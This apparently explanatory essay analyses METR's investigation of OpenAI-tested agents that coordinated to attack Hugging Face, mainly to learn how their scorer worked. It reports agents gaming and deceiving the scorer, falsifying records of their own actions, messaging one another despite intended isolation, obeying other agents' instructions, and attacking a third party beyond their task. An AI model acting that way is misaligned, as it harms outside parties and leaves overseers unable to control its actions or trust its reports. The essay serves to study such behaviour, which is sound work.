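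In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on tasks that involved exploiting software flaws when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them had begun exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attacking agents' main goal was to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to find the answers to their tasks. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research.

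The investigators had evidence beyond the agents' conduct. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before acting. They had an AI system label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

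| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts don't support METR's conclusion by themselves, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two labels and so fit the natural guess as well. The conclusion depends more on a second pass, in which the AI system chose a main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and some agents may have wanted the earlier attempts for what they revealed about the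 scorer.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and were already confident of this, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions. They had also spent days on joint projects to deceive the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of these. METR adds that the agents' interest in Hugging Face dropped after they found nothing useful there about the scorer, but many agents' runs ended at about the same time, which could explain much of the drop.

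The chains of thought matter here because conduct alone would have been misleading. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, and many agents worked hard to get around a check that didn't exist. Someone who knew how the scorer worked, and saw only what the agents did, might have concluded that they couldn't be trying to pass. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the false belief is part of the planner, and an observer who leaves it out will infer the wrong reward.

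An agent's written reasoning can still be a poor guide to what produces its actions, as with Qwen3-32B's row of zeros in arithmetic. METR's investigators also couldn't read most of it. The transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and they had no time to check the labels in detail. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified parts of the record of its own actions, although the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments.

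METR's interpretation is least well supported where it describes the agents as altruistic. Some of them agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the rest. One agent asked to do this wrote "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." An agent might write that because it cared about its peers or because it treated any message from another agent as an instruction. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. This could explain the behaviour without any concern for peers, but following it up was outside the scope of METR's investigation.
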